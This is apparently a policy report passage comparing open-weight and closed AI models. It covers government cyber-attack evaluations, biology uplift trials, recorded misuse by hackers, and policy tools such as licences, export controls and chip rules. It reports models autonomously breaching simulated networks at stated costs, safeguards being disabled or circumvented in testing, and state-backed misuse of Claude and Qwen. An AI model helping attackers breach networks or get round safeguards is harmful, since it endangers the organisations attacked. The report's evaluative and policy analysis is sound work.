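In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of security researchers access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, as Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded three times in ten, and a newer version of Mythos Preview six times. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open models would reach the April level between August and November.

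Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided an early test. The company began offering the model on 16 July and later published its weights, as TechInformed confirms. The two government institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one complete attack in ten attempts. The table compares Kimi K3 with three earlier models on the same network.

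| Model | Weights | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 in 10 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which puts it about five months behind. The most capable American models had meanwhile reached an average of 28.5 steps. Judged by its one complete attack in ten attempts, Kimi K3 had reached the April milestone in about a hundred days, ahead of schedule. But the average number of steps uses more of the data, and ten attempts are too few to compare success rates. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

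Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is a plausible guess, because when a company blocks requests for exploits, its model produces few examples for other developers to train on.

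The security company Irregular found similarly mixed results. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on its set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them early in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open model the company had tested to complete one. Kimi K3 had no confirmed success on a harder set of challenges, which involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's closed model solved 63% of the easy challenges in that set and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite".

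Moonshot's next model mostly settled the question of timing. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Moonshot published the weights in November. It had tried to limit the model's hacking skills, but in December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the model about equal to Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones.

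Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten, on a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software where the model started inside. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside with no password, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model broke into the third network, Zero Energy, in twelve attempts each. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but tested Kimi as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi refused nothing.

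The hacking ability that closed models had in April 2026 had very probably reached open models by November, within the predicted window. The comparison is indirect because it relies on Mythos 5 and different networks. It also leaves out exploit writing, Kimi K3's weak point, which AISI did not test this time. AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open models has broadly held. But the capabilities that reach open models after that gap are more dangerous than before, because closed models improved so much in the spring.

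AISI's warning against treating the lag as a forecast still applies, even after one correct prediction. The lag depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, that have so far chosen to publish their best models. Any of them could stop publishing, or lose access to the chips or closed models' outputs that help them keep up. The lag could also shrink suddenly if a leading closed developer published its weights, or if someone stole and published them.

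### What may spread in 2027

Zero Energy, a network that AISI built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, gives an idea of what could come next. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it has no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested before its release, broke in on all twelve attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the cost of breaking in fell by about 60%. The quickest run took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50.

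AISI had disabled both models' cyber safeguards, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the versions the public can use. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no human defenders were trying to stop them. Even so, the models found routes the designers did not know about, and they built or repaired their own tools.

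OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. A lag of 4 to 7 months would bring its hacking ability to open models between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the best current closed models during 2027. An organisation that is now reasonably secure against an attacker with Kimi K3.1 Pro should not assume that it will still be secure in a year.

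### Biological capability

Much less is known about biological capabilities. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people start an epidemic, so researchers test knowledge, planning and harmless laboratory work instead.

The direct evidence about GLM-5.2 measures its willingness to help. CAISI asked it and several other models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions could score as badly on safety as one that gave good ones. CAISI also notes that people who run the weights themselves can remove refusals, so a determined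 user could obtain at least as much help as these results show.

AISI's tests of frontier models up to October 2025 give the fullest results on competence. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored 38%, and models overtook them early in 2024. AISI also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and marked them out of ten, with a mark below five meaning that an essential part was missing. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. But the models still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

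In the test closest to misuse, people without scientific training wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. The success rate with a model would be about 34% if the internet group's rate were 10%, and about 82% if it were 50%.

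A novice with a workable protocol may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of physical laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use a language model or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the group with a model completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with a model did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to more than a 2.5-fold improvement. The evidence that models at that time helped novices plan is therefore much clearer than the evidence that they helped novices succeed in the laboratory,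 where manual skill, equipment and practice matter.

Neither trial directly measured what today's open models can do. In August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous in biology as it could and found it still weaker than the closed model o3. CAISI has since rated the open model GLM-5.2 as equal in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, which is newer than any model in AISI's biology tests. Open models have therefore probably reached the general level at which closed ones helped novices write protocols, unless their developers removed the relevant knowledge. This is an inference from general ability, and AISI explicitly warns against assuming that the lag it found between open and closed models in hacking applies to other fields.

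In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer for one biological threat had already begun. She pointed to OpenAI's judgement that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Evidence since then supports her view, but it doesn't show how much of the buffer remains. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody knows how far later models have narrowed the gap between helping someone plan the work and helping them carry it out.

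### Recorded misuse

People already use AI models to do harm, and much of the recorded misuse involves closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI models to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and breached a few of them.

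Attackers have also used open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that sent requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen models and ran the commands it returned. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. The software used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so a company could in principle have cut off the attackers' access.

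The largest documented harm from open models is AI-generated imagery of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 such illegal images on one dark-web forum in 2023. Offenders favoured open image generators, which they could run at home and adapt to produce images of a particular child.

A count of known cases can't show which kind of model people misuse more. Anthropic learned of the spying campaign because the hackers' requests passed through its service. If they had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have seen nothing, and the victims might never have learned which model the hackers used. Closed models are also more capable and have more users, so they would probably appear often in known cases even if criminals preferred open models. The lack of any recorded catastrophe involving an open model is better evidence,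 since a catastrophe would be hard to miss, but the open models that are best at hacking have been available for only a few weeks.

### How much do open models add?

Any of these attackers might have managed without an open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) centred *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* on this point, and the paper established marginal risk as the standard way to discuss the subject. They proposed that anyone who claims a danger should specify the threat, then work out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst should then give evidence of what open models add, assess how hard the new risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

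The paper applied these six steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to bioweapons, and found that most had left some out. Several studies of bioweapons had shown that a language model would provide dangerous information but had not checked whether a web search would too. The paper judged the added risk low for hacking, because automatic tools for finding software flaws already existed and defenders could use both the tools and the models. It reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had already made this abuse cheaper and easier.

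The doubt about hacking was reasonable in 2024 but is now largely out of date. A flaw-finding tool still needs a user who knows how to exploit a flaw, but Kimi K3.1 Pro can take over a small, reasonably maintained network by itself for the price of a restaurant meal, at least when nobody is defending it. No earlier public tool let an unskilled person do this. It is still uncertain how often this will work against real organisations that notice an intruder, and how much the same models help those organisations defend themselves.

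In biology, later research has met the demand for a proper comparison, since both trials with novices included a group that had only the internet. AISI's trial showed that models help considerably with written planning, but the laboratory trial did not show that they help novices complete the work. Kapoor and colleagues' doubt therefore remains for the laboratory work, which is the step that matters most. Both trials also measured only what AI adds to the internet, but the marginal risk of an open model also depends on what an attacker could get from a closed one.

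That last comparison changes as developers improve the safeguards on closed models. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to do so with one model as with another released six months earlier. An open model adds little to the danger when a closed model of the same ability is easy to trick, but it adds more as the closed model becomes harder to trick.

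## What can bans, licences and export controls achieve?

Open models have so far gained dangerous capabilities a few months after closed ones. A government that wants more time can ban the use of certain models, license their release, or place duties on the companies that host them. It can also restrict exports of weights and chips, and act against distillation. Each measure applies to different people, and hardly any affect someone who already has a copy of the model.

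### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Toner criticises, argues for using such tools at full strength. It compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments have never relied on defences alone against these weapons. They also keep scarce ingredients such as enriched uranium away from terrorists, and rival powers have cooperated to do so. For AI, the scarce ingredients are chips and weights. The paper therefore wants governments to know where every high-end AI chip is and developers to guard the weights of their most capable models against theft. It also calls for safeguards on the models themselves.

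Supporters of restrictions doubt that giving attackers and defenders the same AI models would leave the two sides even. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and power grid and water plant operators are slow to install software fixes. Where attackers have the advantage, wide access to the models can make the world less safe even if nearly all users mean no harm.

Controls can be worth having even if they leak. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although nuclear know-how leaked more than once. A short delay also has some value. Suppose a new capability would create a 9.5% yearly chance of a successful mass attack, as in the invented example of 10,000 attackers. Keeping the capability from all the attackers for six more months would avoid about a 5% chance of disaster, even if defenders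 did not use the time to prepare.

The comparison between AI models and nuclear weapons is weakest on copying, because each bomb needs its own fissile material, while anyone can copy a model's weights once they are published. Nonproliferation controls therefore have to work before release, and they have to cover every developer near the frontier, including those in China.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

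The American and Chinese governments were both considering restrictions before Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared. In June an American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by CNAS, a security research centre in Washington.

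Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recognised this as an old formula in which Chinese governments insist on both development and security even when the two conflict. He judged in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

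US officials reacted to Kimi K3 within days. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), relaying an Axios report, said they were considering limits on government purchasing and security warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) took the two statements as a coordinated signal and thought some listings seemed certain.

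Much of the American technology industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August, 273 organisations had signed it, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also be breached or misused. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

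In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to accusations that the company wanted a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without releasing the model. His second fear is misuse, for which he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither fear, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open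 or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence takes years. Both sides have money at stake. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Anthropic's competitors, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who use open models.

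On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and science published a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). For large models in general, it sets thresholds of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. These details come from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI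 models abroad, state media says* (2026).

The draft treats open models leniently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls exclude technology that is already public and that new open-source exports get simplified licensing. The state-affiliated account described this licensing as automatic, meaning companies can report an export and proceed at once. It added that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and obtained the right to release models abroad. Foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app or a developer's service does not count as an export.

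Chinese developers have kept publishing model weights. Those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became public in October and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although Kimi, with 2.8 trillion weights, is well above the draft's size threshold. The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final rules appear, companies have to register certain transfers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the United States had by mid-October neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. The main American measure came a month later and concerned access to chips.

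### Fear of misuse and other motives

Neither government acted mainly from fear of misuse. American officials complained mostly about stolen technology. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who see American fear of losing technological dominance. This view suits Beijing, but nothing in the July threats contradicts it.

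China also has its own reasons for openness. A product director at Z.ai has said that Chinese companies currently need to be open for people abroad to use their models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Sharma (2026) compares the strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei. In Sharma's account, China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and gains from the resulting dependence. The October draft, by contrast, would tighten export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents it as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The commerce ministry also mentioned misuse, giving the example of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

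One way to tell the motives apart is to check whether a measure treats equally dangerous models alike. A ban on Chinese models that spared equally capable ones from Amazon or Mistral would do nothing about misuse of the Amazon and Mistral models, and most of the options Washington considered in July were of this kind. The Chinese draft's rules on malicious code address misuse, but automatic licensing would let through most of the models that a foreign attacker could download. A measure adopted for commercial reasons may still reduce misuse, so its effects need to be examined separately from its motives.

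### Bans on use and licences for release

A ban on use would restrict companies and public bodies that obey the law, but not criminals, foreign users or anyone who runs a model privately, so it would delay misuse very little. The burden would fall on honest users. Uren points out that American companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, run on the companies' own machines and do useful security work, as Hugging Face found in July. A ban limited to government systems is easier to defend, because an agency may reasonably not trust a foreign model with its secrets, but that concern is separate from misuse.

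An Entity List designation would be an awkward substitute for a ban. The list legally restricts what Americans supply to a company, and downloading a file supplies the company with nothing. A listing also would not remove weights that people have already downloaded. ChinaTechNews nevertheless writes that it would effectively block American access to the listed laboratories' technology. It would probably deter cautious corporate users, and it would make it harder for the developer to buy American chips and services.

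Licensing works earlier, before the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. Developers would need permission to publish the weights of any model above some level of ability. A licence binds only developers within the government's reach, so it would not stop developers elsewhere or anyone who steals the weights. It delays access only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equally good model. The strongest open models are currently Chinese, so an American licence would hardly delay the best open model. A further argument, published in Just Security, a legal and policy journal, is that shutting down American open models would send the world's users to Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, likewise wants the United States to develop safer open models so that it does not cede the field.

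A Chinese licensing system that actually refused some models would achieve much more, because the best open model would then be one published by an American or European developer. If the American and Chinese governments both refused to license the same dangerous capabilities, few companies elsewhere could release models with those capabilities for some time. Amodei and *Superintelligence Strategy* both note that fear of biological terrorism gives the two governments a common interest in doing this.

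Licensing decisions can also be wrong. CNAS warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, a dangerous model may pass a poorly set threshold and then spread worldwide. A regulator who fears that mistake may refuse harmless models, and small developers are the least able to handle the expense and delay. These problems are a stronger reason to limit licences to the most capable models than to exempt open models from scrutiny altogether. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans on open models "a terrible idea" but holds that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

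### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Governments could instead order hosting sites to take down a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop offering it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act on misuse. There are far fewer of these firms than users, and they have customers and property within a court's reach.

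One objection to restricting open models is that the files will leak. File-sharing networks and foreign sites would carry copies, and a determined group would find one. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about a day and a half to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

Supporters of such orders reply that leaks don't make them useless. Someone who finds a copy of Kimi K3 on an obscure site must still check that nobody has tampered with it, obtain a machine with about eight expensive chips and set up the software. That is much more trouble than opening an account with a hosting company. Online piracy similarly survives takedowns, but many people still pay for films because paying is easier. This argument is convincing for impulsive or unskilled attackers, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service. It also applies mainly to the largest models, because a model that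 runs on a laptop needs no host and fits on a memory stick.

Banning a model from legitimate hosts may also make its misuse harder to detect. In 2025, Russian military hackers relied on a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off their access. If a ban had kept Qwen off the site, they might have given up, but they had the means to rent a server and run the model themselves. A hosting ban would therefore help a government if it deterred more attackers than it made harder to detect, and nobody has measured either.

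A narrower rule would leave the models available but require companies that run them for users to filter dangerous requests. The rule would be harder to apply to companies that only rent out machines, since they usually can't see what a customer runs, and requiring them to look would be a form of surveillance.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced closed models on the American export control list. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can practically contain such weights once they are published. The Trump administration then abandoned the rule.

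The US government returned to export law on 12 June 2026, this time to control closed models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

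Commentators concluded that export controls suit physical goods better than digital ones. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the stronger claim that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors can track objects by their serial numbers. The June order is a counterexample to that claim. It cut off access within hours, which was possible because one company held the weights. But the order was clumsy, and its legal basis was uncertain. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, export controls apply most clearly to weights and less clearly to access to a running model.

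For an open model, the same kind of letter would work only before release. Nobody can publish a file to Americans alone, so an export licence for an open model is in practice a licence to publish it at all. An article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who obtained the weights, which would end open access. It also argues that export controls do little about misuse at home.

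### Chip controls

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei calls such controls the most direct way to keep China from overtaking American AI. These controls apply to chip makers and their customers, but not to people who run models that have already been released. They are also hard to target at misuse, because the chips that train a dangerous model also train harmless ones.

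Chinese developers have partly avoided the restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department released a rule on this remote access on 16 November 2026. The new limits cover some advanced computing resources outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and American companies' measures against distillation as a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

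EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. If a new capability appears in closed models at a random moment and Moonshot's next release reproduces it, the average wait is half the interval, so doubling the interval to twelve months would raise the average wait from three months to six. If Moonshot alone determined when open models caught up in hacking, the present lag of 4 to 7 months would become about 7 to 10. Other developers may fill the gap and shorten the delay, but a company with less computing power may also release models that are weaker as well as later.

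The effect of export controls on chips will probably fade. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. According to a Brookings commentary relayed by the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026), the restrictions led Chinese developers to concentrate on efficiency and on gaining users, often by keeping their models open. The controls may therefore have encouraged the cheap open models that now worry Washington, though it is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, since every developer gains from cheaper training. The controls also reduce American chip makers' sales and protect Chinese chip makers from American competition.

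### Action against distillation

Amodei argues that distilling American models lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, putting them within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the adaptation buffer without restricting open release.

Other experts think distillation matters less. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that it could explain Kimi K3's performance, according to Uren. His view carries some weight because OpenAI is among the companies with most to gain from blaming distillation. Lambert also thinks people overstate its effect, and expects it to shrink as training methods change. Settling the question would require knowing how good Kimi K3 would have been without American models' outputs, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

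Developers of closed models can act against distillation without waiting for a law. Zhou writes that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract its models' reasoning and introduced several countermeasures. One stops users from altering the record of a conversation, because doing so could reveal reasoning the company wants to keep private. Such measures apply to every customer of the closed model, so honest developers also lose some freedom. They do not stop anyone from distilling an open model instead, and if that model has acquired a closed model's skills, distillation can pass them on.

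Governments can add penalties, but they would first have to define the offence. The industry letter's signatories point out that distillation is an ordinary way to improve and check models, and they ask for laws only against unlawful extraction. Amodei agrees with them on this point. As of mid-October, the American executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

For preventing misuse, limiting which answers a distiller can collect may matter more than stopping distillation. If blocked requests explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits, filters on closed models are already slowing the spread of a dangerous skill to open ones, while barely affecting people who want a model for anything else.

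### How much is a short delay worth?

Sayash Kapoor, the first author of the 2024 paper on marginal risk, argues that restrictions achieve a delay of months at best. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation requires controlling every capable developer in the world, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. They prefer resilience, which does not depend on secrecy.

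Most of the evidence from 2026 supports Kapoor. Bans on use would barely delay attackers, an American release licence would do little while China leads in open models, and the newest chip rule reportedly causes a delay of only months. But "at best" is too strong, because a joint refusal by the United States and China to allow the release of models with a particular capability could cause a considerably longer delay. Very few developers elsewhere could train an equivalent. Even that delay would end if training keeps getting cheaper, because companies that are now too small to compete would reach today's frontier.

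A delay of several months also helps more against some threats than others. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it in days, and its customers can install the fix within weeks, so half a year is a long time for a well-run organisation, though not for a water plant with twenty-year-old equipment. Vaccines, stockpiles and better air filtration take years, so months of delay help most there if governments repeat them or are already building the defences. Restriction is therefore a poor substitute for resilience in biology, the field where Amodei and many others fear open models most. But refusing to release a model with a clear and severe biological capability could still prevent an attack before the defences are ready.

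### Who would control the remaining models?

Restricting open models leaves the most capable AI with a few companies and the governments that can command them. The signatories of the July letter warn of "single points of failure", because a flaw in one widely used closed model could harm all its customers at once. They also fear weaker competition and dependence on a few providers. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a society that relies for safety on keeping AI in a few hands is badly prepared for when that control fails.

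The best recent example is the June order on Anthropic's models, in which a single letter from a cabinet secretary cut off every customer in the world from two leading models. Mayer Brown reports that by the end of June the government had authorised release to selected trusted partners. It lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the letter. Anthropic's foreign customers could not vote for the government that did this and had no practical way to appeal. Businesses built on an open model could have carried on working. An article in Lawfare criticises the wider assumption that the United States can stay ahead and take most of the economic gain by denying its best models to rivals.

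Open weights spread power unevenly, because the owner of 100,000 chips can run far more copies of the same model than a university with eight. Amodei's point about secret military models is also correct, though limited. A ban on open models would not stop an authoritarian state that has the most powerful AI, but open models would not necessarily protect anyone from that state either. Still, access to a somewhat weaker model gives hospitals, small countries and opposition newspapers an alternative when a supplier or a government turns against them. As the restricted models become more capable, that alternative becomes more valuable, but a terrorist could also do more harm with it.

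The scope of a restriction therefore matters. Blocking the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus takes very little from people who want an independent supplier of AI, particularly if the developer can remove that knowledge and then release the model. A rule that covers all models above a certain size or price takes much more from them.

### Speech and the encryption precedent

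American governments face a constitutional obstacle that the Chinese government does not. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Supporters of that view can argue that publishing a model communicates scientific results to other researchers, who study and adapt it. Opponents can argue that no human wrote or can read the billions of numbers in a weights file, and that most people download them to make a machine do something. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as open and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. A court would probably look for quick licensing decisions, clear criteria and prompt judicial review.

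Advocates of open models often cite the dispute over encryption. Until the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. PGP's supporters also published its source code in printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into working software.

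The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Another appeal court decided in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech but allowed the restriction because it was aimed at what the program did. A law aimed at a model's ability to help build weapons might survive for the same reason, even if weights are speech.

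A ban on Chinese models would raise a First Amendment question about the rights of Americans who want to download them. Moonshot, in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The main statute behind American economic sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked a ban on the video app TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

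The export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, but they also left people less secure. American companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened products for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weak keys. Borders have not stopped the copying of either encryption software or AI models, but frontier models are much harder to produce. A competent mathematician could write a strong cipher at home, while a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and a large computing cluster, so a government has a better chance of controlling it before release. Encryption is also mainly used for protection, whereas open models are useful for both attack and defence.

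### Europe's conditions for release

The European Union regulates the release of open models but does not ban it. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any developer that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some requirements, such as providing technical documentation to regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

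This exemption ends when a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, though existing copies would remain. A recital in the act recognises this difficulty and stresses early notice to the Commission when a developer plans an open release.

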